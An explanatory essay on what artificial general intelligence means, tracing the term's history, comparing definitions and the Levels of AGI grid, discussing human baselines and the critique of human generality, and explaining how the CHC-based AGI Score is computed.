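# Artificial general intelligence as the match of a well-educated adult, and how to measure the distance to it

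## What is artificial general intelligence, and why are a calculator and a translator not examples of it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is capable across the range of mental tasks people can do. Narrow AI, by contrast, performs only one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, noted in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that until very recently every AI system in practical use had clearly been narrow.

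Beyond that outline, researchers disagree about how many tasks a system must manage, how well it must do them and which people to compare it with. One of the most precise definitions comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors use a well-educated adult as the standard. To count as an AGI, a system must be at least as versatile as such a person in its thinking, and at least as proficient. Versatility is how many kinds of cognitive task a system can do, and proficiency is how well it does each. People easily mistake proficiency for versatility, because a machine that does one thing astonishingly well tends to look clever in general. Researchers coined the term AGI largely to distinguish the two.

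### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a nanotechnology conference in 1997. He feared that machines able to run factories and armies without people would help to set off an arms race, and he called such machines "advanced artificial general intelligence". They would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and serve in almost any industrial or military role that would otherwise need a human mind. His criterion was whether they could replace people in jobs that ranged from running a mine to planning a battle, and they did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious.

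The term in use today arose separately. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel traces it to an email. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel remembers the suggestion coming in about 2002 and the book in 2005, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, gives 2001 and 2007. The book is dated 2007.

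The word "general" was added to "AI" because the field had begun with general ambitions and then narrowed. Raji and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), point to the General Problem Solver of 1959, which was meant to solve a range of problems with one program and to provide a theory of problem solving. The project failed, but it helped to establish general intelligence as a goal. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018), Geffner writes that early programs tended to fail on cases their programmers had not foreseen. Some programmers responded by narrowing the subject until they could write down all the knowledge it needed, which produced "expert systems". After an impasse in the 1980s, research moved towards algorithms for well-defined mathematical tasks.

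By the time the two editors were looking for a title, "AI" in practice meant specialised programs. Pennachin and Goertzel's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, classed the vast bulk of the field as narrow AI, such as programs for chess, medical diagnosis and algebraic calculation. Their book, *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), also reprinted a complaint by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, that it had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that during the slump of the 1990s people took anyone who talked of building real thinking machines for "a nutcase". A separate name gave researchers with that ambition a shared way to identify their work.

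The inventor Ray Kurzweil already used the term "strong AI", but Goertzel had two objections to it. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the makers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitable program really has a mind, while Goertzel and Pennachin were interested in what a program could do. The word "general" was also attractive because it recalled the general factor, or *g*, the statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests.

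Nobody defined the new term precisely. According to CXOToday's *DeepMind Defines Artificial General Intelligence*, Legg recalls that an exact definition seemed unnecessary because the term then referred to a field of study rather than something anyone expected to build soon. A loose definition was reasonable for a book title, but it became a problem once companies began to announce that they were close to building artificial general intelligence.

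### What people mean by it now

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine well-known definitions and near-definitions. Most of the definitions now in use belong to one of three families:

- On the cognitive view, an AGI can do the mental tasks that people can typically do, and Hendrycks and his co-authors work within this family.
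- On the learning view, an AGI can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a person can, whatever it knows at the start.
- On the economic view, which OpenAI adopted in its charter, an AGI outperforms people at most work that has economic value.

The same machine can rate differently under these views. A system that did most of the world's bookkeeping, legal drafting and programming, but could not learn the rules of a new card game, would do well on the economic view and badly on the learning view. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the result an "illusion of consensus", in which people share a word and assume that they share a goal. They argue that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding aim. Their warning applies even to someone who wants to keep the term, because a claim that AGI has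 or has not arrived means little without a definition.

A *model* is the trained core of a modern AI system, a very large mathematical function whose settings developers adjust using data until its outputs are useful. Developers train a *language model* mainly by having it predict the next word in large amounts of text. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the AI system. Burnell and colleagues include instructions, answer format and access to tools among these conditions. Without a baseline, a benchmark score of 80% is hard to interpret, because people might score 30% or 99%.

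A *jagged* system is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to leading models that perform at expert level on hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. As evidence of this pattern, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked much the same.

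Someone who can translate a contract can nearly always also summarise it, say whom it favours and draft a polite reply, so inferring a person's other abilities from one of them works fairly well. Machines' abilities are jagged, so a machine that can translate the contract may not be able to do the other tasks.

### A calculator, a translator and a chess engine

A pocket calculator multiplies two nine-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it cannot work out by itself what five tickets cost if three cost £24. Somebody has to see that the problem calls for dividing 24 by 3 and multiplying by 5, and then press the keys. Musser describes pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow because they exceed human proficiency in a single skill and have no versatility. Making them faster would not make them more versatile, because a person would still have to choose the calculation.

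The translator is a better test than the calculator, because language seems much closer to thought than arithmetic does. A dedicated translation program, such as one that turns foreign street signs into English, may translate better than most bilingual people. But if a user gives it a letter from a landlord and wants to know whether the rent is going up and how to object, the program can only translate the letter. If the user types in those questions, it will translate them instead of answering them.

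A language model can translate the letter, answer the question and write the objection, and nobody had to build it as a translator. Its basic training task, predicting the next word, is as specific as a chess engine's, but the results are very different. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google attributes this to the grammar and the considerable knowledge of the world that a model has to acquire to predict text well. Agüera y Arcas suspects that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. That is a conjecture, and it does not hold for people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics. The breadth of the models is easier to establish than the reason for it, because users often get sensible answers to requests that no developer listed in advance.

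For decades, chess was the main example of a task that seemed to require real intelligence. In 1997, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* attributes the win mainly to speed, since the machine could search billions of moves in the time a person needs for perhaps hundreds. That kind of search can't play draughts until programmers supply the rules and a way to judge positions, and it can't advise a beginner who keeps getting discouraged. Later engines play far better than Deep Blue but are no more versatile.

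*Generative AI vs. AGI* describes a practical way to recognize a narrow system, and it fits all these machines. If the context or the task changes slightly, people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure the system to make it work as well as it did. A general system should cope with situations quite different from those its creators had in mind.

A system can therefore be narrow or general, and either weak or strong. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes a bad chess program as narrow and weak, Deep Blue as narrow and strong, and the early language model GPT-2 as perhaps general and weak. AGI is both general and strong. Generality and strength are continuous scales, as Todd points out, so the threshold for AGI is partly a choice. Most definitions set it at the human level.

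### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and her co-authors at Google DeepMind turned the same idea into a grid. They drew on the levels of driving automation that engineers use for cars, and wanted a series of named levels instead of a single threshold. The rows give performance, which is how well a system does compared with humans. The columns give generality, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. "General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

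| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | not applicable | calculator software, compiler | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people doing small tasks online) |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU (an early rule-based program) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | not yet achieved |
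| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (spelling and grammar), DALL-E 2 (images) | not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo (the board game Go) | not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero, Stockfish (chess) | artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults, not the whole world's population. This is a harder standard than a random sample of adults, and the comparison group changes from task to task, whereas Hendrycks et al. use a single well-educated adult.

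To belong in the general column, a system must meet the row's standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks. They therefore rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall. They thought the next level, Competent AGI, best matched many earlier ideas of AGI.

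The calculator is at Level 0, the top row of the grid, because it is not counted as AI. The rows below rank systems by performance, and by arithmetic alone the calculator would belong in the bottom row with AlphaFold, since it outperforms everyone. AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go, but it is still in the narrow column because three board games are a clearly scoped set of tasks. The grid has no translation program, but a sign-reading translation app appears in a companion table about how much control people keep over an AI system. The table lists the app as AI used as a tool, the sort of use that a Competent Narrow AI would probably support.

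The placements in "Levels of AGI" are approximate, as the paper acknowledges. It rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but no higher because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. But the Expert level refers to skilled adults, and most people cannot draw. Compared with working illustrators, DALL-E 2 might have ranked lower.

A more serious gap is that the grid has no test. Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks make up the list or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates the grid highly for treating generality as an explicit axis. It criticizes the grid for not explaining in enough detail how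 human percentiles translate into levels, and for having no fixed procedure for revisions, which leaves them to the laboratory that wrote it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the two columns treat generality as a property that a system either has or lacks, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports. Their own scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five degrees of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. The objection is sound about the table, but the two columns simplify the definition in the text. There, Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can widen by degrees.

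In spring 2026 Todd went through the criteria and still rated the models of the time Emerging. He judged them superhuman at reading and recalling text, and expert at programming tasks that take several hours and at mathematical and scientific questions with known answers. But he also listed things they did worse than almost any person, such as managing a job that lasts more than a couple of days, finding their way around visually, or learning from experience over more than about a week.

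Part of that list is out of date. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, in September 2026. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks that people manage without much trouble, went from unsolvable to solved in six months. Goertzel, who uses Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. That may be a fair comment about genius, but a system that keeps up with a veteran researcher on the work he gives it is well above the median skilled adult on those tasks, which is the standard for the grid's Competent row.

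Level 1, "somewhat better than an unskilled person", therefore no longer describes the best models, which program at expert level. Whether they have reached Level 2 depends on the meaning of "most" and on the list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues left open. If the list consists mainly of writing, programming, mathematics and factual questions, the best models qualify as Competent AGI and exceed that level on many tasks. If it gives heavy weight to projects that last for weeks and to skills that a system must acquire and keep, it is still unclear whether they qualify.

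### A thousand tools behind one menu

Suppose a company puts a thousand narrow programs behind one menu, including a translator, a calculator, a chess engine and a route planner. Each program is excellent at its own job, but it is hard to say whether together they make a general system.

By a simple count, the menu is general. Under the working definition in *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025), a system is general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks, and a thousand counts as large. But the count depends on how the tasks are divided. A translation program that handles 100 languages in every direction covers 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs. It is more general than the whole menu if each pair counts as a task, but only as general as the calculator if translation counts as one. Generality can also be measured in other ways. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list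 eight notions of generality used in machine learning, including variety of tasks, which the menu has plenty of, and performance on tasks or data that were absent from training, which it may lack entirely.

Researchers who evaluate AI have long known about this problem. In *AI Evaluation* (2014), Hernández-Orallo describes growing impatience with a "big-switch approach", named after the programming instruction that checks which case it has been given and jumps to the code for that case. He also found limited breadth in contests meant to reward broader ability. Many good entrants in a competition for general game-playing programs would have failed at a set of old video games, and vice versa.

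It is difficult to defend excluding the menu from AGI because it is a collection of separate parts with no single mind among them. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues observe that the human brain also has modules with different functions, and they would test a system as a whole. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a thesis on general decision-making programs, does not rule out that a general agent might be nothing more than a scheduler for a collection of specialised ones. If these views are right, the menu can be excluded only because there is something it cannot do.

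A menu of narrow programs falls short of a general system at the first request that no one made a tool for. Suppose a user has a Portuguese recipe for six people and wants it in English, for four, one of whom cannot eat nuts. The translator returns an English recipe, and the calculator multiplies each quantity by 4/6 if somebody types the quantities in. Unless another program happens to deal with ingredients, none will flag that marzipan contains almonds. No program chooses which tool to use when, or carries the result of one over to the next. A person using the menu can do all this without much effort, but then the generality belongs to the person. The arrangement resembles Mechanical Turk, which is in the general column of the grid at Level 0 because people do the thinking.

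If a program takes over the person's job of choosing among a thousand tools, no programmer can write it a rule for every combination, because the tools form 999,000 ordered pairs and almost a billion ordered triples. A scheduler that handles unlisted requests must work out what the user wants, break it into steps and judge whether the result makes sense. Those skills are most of what people mean by general ability. Language models already do some of this when they call on other programs to cover their weak spots. Such a system's generality comes from the part that chooses among the tools, which remain narrow.

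Some tasks lie beyond any combination of the tools. Suppose someone invents a card game this morning, writes its rules on half a page and asks the system to play a hand. A system made only of specialised tools could not start, because none of them fits the task, alone or in sequence. Most adults would play badly for a few rounds and then improve. The founders of the field cared about this difference. The 2007 book includes in its definition of AGI the ability to learn to solve problems that a system did not know about when it was created, and Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the field's foundations, write of generalising broadly to fundamentally new areas. Morris and colleagues support the same requirement on practical grounds, since developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every use that people will find for it.

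The company can add tool number 1,001 for the card game, but the menu will then fail at the next invented game. Each repair needs a programmer, which is Goertzel's sign of a narrow system. A fixed, public benchmark therefore cannot settle whether a system is general, because a developer who knows the items can prepare for each of them. So Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, and Burnell and colleagues want test items that stay private.

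A single failure is weak evidence that a system isn't general, because people also fail at unfamiliar tasks. Goertzel concedes that "general" is slightly misleading, since no real intelligence is good at everything. For Morris and colleagues, failure counts against a system when the task is one that people can typically do, so a human baseline is essential. If most adults cannot follow the half page of rules either, the fault is in the rules. Morris and colleagues also allow that a system that keeps passing new tasks is general for practical purposes, even if it might still fail some test, because the remaining failures eventually become too peculiar to matter.

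By that standard, an enormous bundle of tools could in principle count as general. No one could build it, because its makers would need to foresee nearly everything that people will ever ask. A bundle therefore differs from a general system in degree, and testers can measure the difference by how performance falls as tasks move away from what the makers planned for. The thousand tools fail at everything outside their list, while a language model's performance falls unevenly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes how a model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A tester who sees a model succeed at a few new tasks has therefore learned rather little about how it will do on the next one.

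## Why compare an AI with a well-educated adult?

To judge whether an AI is general, testers need a list of tasks and a kind of person to compare it with. Morris and colleagues varied the kind of person from task to task, while Hendrycks and colleagues used the same kind throughout. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, requires an AGI to "match or exceed" a well-educated adult in both versatility and proficiency at cognitive tasks.

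The paper divides versatility into ten abilities, from general knowledge to hearing. A system that writes superb essays but forgets every conversation overnight lacks versatility. Most tasks come with a pass mark or examples that set the required proficiency. A system that attempts everything but gets half of it wrong is not proficient.

The words "match or exceed" make the adult's level of ability a minimum. An AI that does arithmetic a million times faster than any person can still be an AGI, but the extra speed cannot make up for a missing ability, because each ability adds at most a fixed amount to the total score.

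"Well-educated" is harder to define. The paper defines general knowledge as things that most well-educated people know, or that are important enough for most of them to have come across. The sample questions include what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete and what the Congress of Vienna was trying to achieve. Full marks require more than those questions suggest. A system earns full marks in each of science, social science and history by getting the top grade in two subjects on the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take for college-level courses. That grade often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or higher. Full marks on a test of abstract patterns start at the 90th percentile of a human population, and the algebra questions include competition problems.

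Few graduates would pass all of these tests. If nine in ten educated adults reached the standard in each of ten unrelated abilities, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, would reach it in all ten. People who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so the real share would be higher, but several of the paper's thresholds exclude far more than one person in ten. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, not merely someone with a college degree.

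### What the standard leaves out

The definition excludes motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind, not the quality of a machine's sensors and moving parts. Morris and colleagues similarly held that physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) describes Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. Excluding physical skills therefore removes some of the tasks on which machines are furthest behind, and an AGI in this sense might be unable to lay a table. The exclusion is not complete, since the speed tests include how fast and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer.

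The standard also excludes specialised job know-how. Most well-educated adults could not price a reinsurance contract or fit a boiler, so an AGI need not be able to either. Hendrycks and his co-authors call their target human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and warn that the score does not directly predict how much work machines will take over.

They also exclude the pooled knowledge of all educated people. One graduate knows organic chemistry and another knows property law, but nobody knows everything that graduates know between them. According to Johnson, the researcher Chen, who argues that current language models already have general intelligence, considers it a common misconception that an AGI must know everything and solve every problem, because no individual can do either.

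Another limit, which the paper describes as regrettable, is that its examples are in English and several concern American affairs. A well-educated adult in Osaka who reads no English would fail the reading and writing tests as they stand. The paper leaves adapting the tests to other languages and cultures for future work.

### Calculus under six human standards

Other researchers compare AI with different groups of people, and the choice of group can reverse the conclusion about the same machine. For example, *A Definition of AGI* includes a calculus question: for what value of *k* does the area under the curve *kx*·e^(−2*x*), from *x* = 0 to infinity, equal 1? Integration by parts, a standard technique, shows that the area under *x*·e^(−2*x*) is 1/4, so *k* must be 4.

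The paper gives calculus two points out of 100. A system earns one for the computational problems of a first course and the other for more advanced material, including this question and functions of several variables. A system that passes the first course but cannot go further would therefore get half marks against the well-educated adult. Only that verdict follows from a published rule, and the others below are estimates.

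| Standard | Who sets the level in calculus | Verdict on the first-course system |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | someone who has probably forgotten calculus or never learned it | passes easily |
| Google DeepMind's 2026 sample | representative adults who finished secondary school | probably well above the median |
| Well-educated adult | someone who has mastered several calculus courses | half marks |
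| Skilled adults (Levels of AGI) | people who know calculus, such as engineers and mathematics teachers | probably below the median |
| Top expert | the best mathematician in the field | fails |
| Humanity combined | a whole research field working for years | fails |

The average adult is the oldest of these standards in the modern debate. Shane Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that an AGI can do the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do. Most people cannot do calculus, so an AGI might not need to either. Legg now calls this "minimal AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, and reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the entire human range, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The gap between average and well-educated is wide. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024), which used the average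 American as its standard, cites 2022 census figures showing that only 37% of adults aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree.

Legg's colleagues at Google DeepMind, Burnell and coauthors, have since proposed something in between, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They want to sample widely to see the full range of human ability. They set a minimum level of schooling because real situations call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults, and often through formal education. The minimum is low enough that the sample would represent about nine in ten American adults, most of them without a bachelor's degree, since only 9% had not finished high school in the same census figures.

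This standard has a practical advantage over the well-educated adult, because testers can recruit such a sample and measure the spread of its scores. They can then report that a system beats half of the people, or 99% of them. Burnell and colleagues caution that even a good sample will miss some of the most exceptional people, so a system at the 99th percentile would need more scrutiny. Beating the median in all ten of their categories is also harder than beating it in one. If the categories were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would manage it.

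"Levels of AGI" compares AI with skilled adults, who can be a tougher comparison group for rare skills than for common ones. An adult who took one calculus course twenty years ago would do badly against working engineers. Hardly anyone is at the median of skilled adults in calculus, law, Portuguese and the violin all at once, so a machine that managed this would be more versatile than almost any individual. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a higher standard for full AGI, which must do roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better. It classes an AI at the average human level as "weak" AGI.

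*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) represents humanity combined as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It uses "artificial superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform such a group on virtually any task. The fixed date matters because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without it, they could match any machine by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Every human standard has this problem, including the well-educated adult, who can do much more with an AI assistant than without one. Morris and colleagues left open whether the people in a comparison should have such tools, and suggested that the answer may depend on the task.

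AI systems have moved through these standards quickly. Hendrycks and his co-authors gave OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, neither of the two calculus points, although it would probably have beaten an adult chosen at random. GPT-5, released in 2025, got both. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which OpenAI used AI to construct a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. That calculus is far beyond any university course, but it would still earn only two points. Comparing the best systems with a well-educated adult is therefore no longer informative in calculus, and is most useful for the abilities in which machines are still behind.

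### How human baselines go wrong

Researchers often test their chosen group badly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of human baselines that found small samples, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. Researchers also tend to test whoever is easy to find, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd-workers.

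A small sample of people can by itself make a comparison inconclusive. If 14 out of 20 volunteers solve a problem, their success rate is 70%, but the usual margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. A model that scores 85% therefore has not clearly beaten the population the volunteers came from. With 1,000 volunteers, the margin would be about 3 points.

A large sample doesn't make a human baseline useful if it contains the wrong people. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, Romero and colleagues report that experts in each field average about 70% and that leading models score 85% to 88%. "Above human level" on this test therefore means above specialists, a much stronger claim than it would be on a test whose baseline came from crowd-workers.

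Scores are also not comparable if the test conditions differ too much, for example if the people have two minutes and no calculator while the model has an hour and a search engine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers disclose how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and any important difference between their test and the model's. Readers could then recognise a poor baseline, though disclosure would not fix it.

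*A Definition of AGI* has a similar problem. Its thresholds come from many sources, including percentiles of AP candidates, who are mostly teenagers, and published human scores of 86% on a logic benchmark and 87.5% on a benchmark about other people's beliefs. Each figure describes a different group, so together they do not describe any actual set of well-educated adults. Burnell and colleagues list the paper among efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. The criticism is fair, and recruiting the sample they propose would fix the problem.

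Romero and colleagues propose an easier fix, which uses the whole world population as the reference. They collected test questions with known human success rates, from sources such as school surveys and adult reasoning tests, and had a language model rate how much each question depends on 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. They then gave language models each question with a description of the people who had taken it and their success rate. From this, the models estimated what share of the world's population would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, language and what people forget after leaving school.

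The researchers convert that share, *p*, into a difficulty level using the formula *L* = −log_B(*p*). The base *B* is how many times fewer people succeed at each level than at the one below. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1. The calculus question above is at level 2 if one person in a hundred worldwide can solve it, whichever class or website the original volunteers came from.

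Romero and colleagues fitted the base to the data and found that it was about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, but close to 1 for comprehension, where questions that the language model had rated as harder were barely more difficult for people. Without this correction, "level 3" would mean something different for each ability.

Nobody can check the worldwide estimates directly, so the researchers tested the method on a smaller problem, predicting a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the best model was wrong by 3 percentage points on average, while reusing the subgroup's success rate gave an error of about 7. The method did much worse on TIMSS, a survey of schoolchildren's mathematics and science in dozens of countries. Errors rose to between 12 and 16 points, and the estimates had a correlation of roughly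 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroup's unadjusted rates.

TIMSS is the more relevant case, because a convenient sample differs from the world population in its countries and school systems. The worldwide figures are therefore rough estimates at best. Romero and colleagues expect better models to improve them, but acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that the errors grow with cultural distance.

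### Are people general at all?

All these standards treat humans as a model of generality. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that is a mistake. In 2025 he called human generality "simply an illusion," arguing that people notice only the problems they can imagine (Fast Company, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*, 2025). He makes the full case in a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues.

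Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people then defined "general" to fit themselves. Their main example is that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays far better is not particularly hard to write. People can handle only a tiny fraction of the tasks that a computer could in principle carry out. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore call the well-educated-adult definition inconsistent, because it treats specialised humans as general, and needlessly narrow, because it ignores valuable tasks that no human can do. They would rather have many specialists than one generalist, since a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them.

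Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly to LeCun in December 2025, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis distinguished general intelligence from universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. In his view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can do only a small fraction of the possible tasks. Their argument is stronger, because what someone could learn in a million years is not a very useful standard for machines.

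*A Definition of AGI* relies on the more modest claim that human beings are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a test should start with them. The chess example does little to weaken this claim, which does not require people to be good at everything. It shows that people have limited proficiency at chess, but the definition also concerns versatility. Carlsen can read a contract, comfort a child and learn a new card game, none of which the chess engine that beats him can do.

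The argument from the number of possible tasks is also weak because almost none of those tasks would be useful to anyone. Goldfeder and colleagues recognise this. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, which they would measure by how fast a system learns. Of the tasks beyond human ability, it covers only those with "utility", a term they do not define. The system must also be able to learn to outdo people at anything people can do, so the new goal still includes a human standard. The Legg–Hutter score is a theoretical measure that does not refer to people. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. But Genewein and colleagues, who use it as a theoretical background, note that no computer could run the agent that maximises it.

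Still, the single example of humans shows only that a certain set of abilities is enough for general intelligence, and the definition also needs every one of them to be necessary. A system that cannot keep a musical beat loses a point on the AGI Score, even though it might be as versatile as anyone in every way that matters to its users. Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines probably have cognitive processes that people lack. A test built from human abilities would miss those processes.

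LeCun and his co-authors are right that matching a person would be a poor final goal for AI research, but it is still a useful milestone. Well-educated adults are familiar, testers can examine them, and a society built around them has good reason to want to know when machines can match them. "Human-level AI", a term Hendrycks and his co-authors also use, would be a more accurate name for this milestone than AGI.

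### What may come before or after AGI

*A Definition of AGI* lists several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after this milestone. Some would be dangerous without being general, such as an AI that can design and produce a pandemic pathogen or run a cyber campaign against a power grid. Three others are easy to confuse with AGI:

- *Recursive AI* can carry out the whole of AI research and development by itself and produce markedly more advanced systems without human input.
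- *Replacement AI* does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, physical work included, so that human labour is economically obsolete.
- *Superintelligence* greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Recursive AI could come before AGI, because AI research depends on programming, mathematics and a sense of which experiments are worth running, and hardly at all on other abilities such as recognising a tune. It could also come later, because the research requires specialist knowledge that most well-educated adults lack. Replacement AI needs capable robots and low running costs, so a system could match an adult in every mental ability and still fall short because it can't do physical work or costs more per hour than the person it would replace.

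Superintelligence may not be far beyond AGI. Genewein and colleagues point out that current models are superhuman in many respects but lack generality, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. It will resemble a well-educated adult only in its weakest abilities. Its owners will also be able to copy it, along with everything it has learned, and run as many copies at once as their computers allow.

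## How is the AGI Score worked out?

The AGI Score runs from 0% to 100%, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI under the well-educated-adult definition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and his co-authors add up a system's marks for ten abilities, each worth 10 points, to get the score. They took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from intelligence test results. In 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

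### What CHC theory contributes

Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to study the scores of many people on many tests. It identifies a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. For example, people with a large vocabulary usually understand what they read, but vocabulary predicts less well how accurately they can picture an object from behind.

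CHC theory sorts the results of more than a century of this work into three layers. The general factor, *g*, is at the top. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as working memory, visual processing and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, with several under each broad one. Visual processing, for instance, includes spatial scanning, the ability to find a target or a route in a complicated picture.

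The theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which is reasoning in new situations, from crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and skill built up through experience. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while crystallised knowledge peaks later and stays fairly stable for longer. A retired accountant may know more tax law than ever but take longer than she used to when working out an unfamiliar puzzle. This gives psychologists a reason to score the two separately.

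*A Definition of AGI* describes CHC theory as the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but also refers readers to psychologists who have challenged it. Since the revisions of the late 1990s and 2000s, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time have followed the theory, openly or not. Kevin McGrew, who helped write its modern version, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

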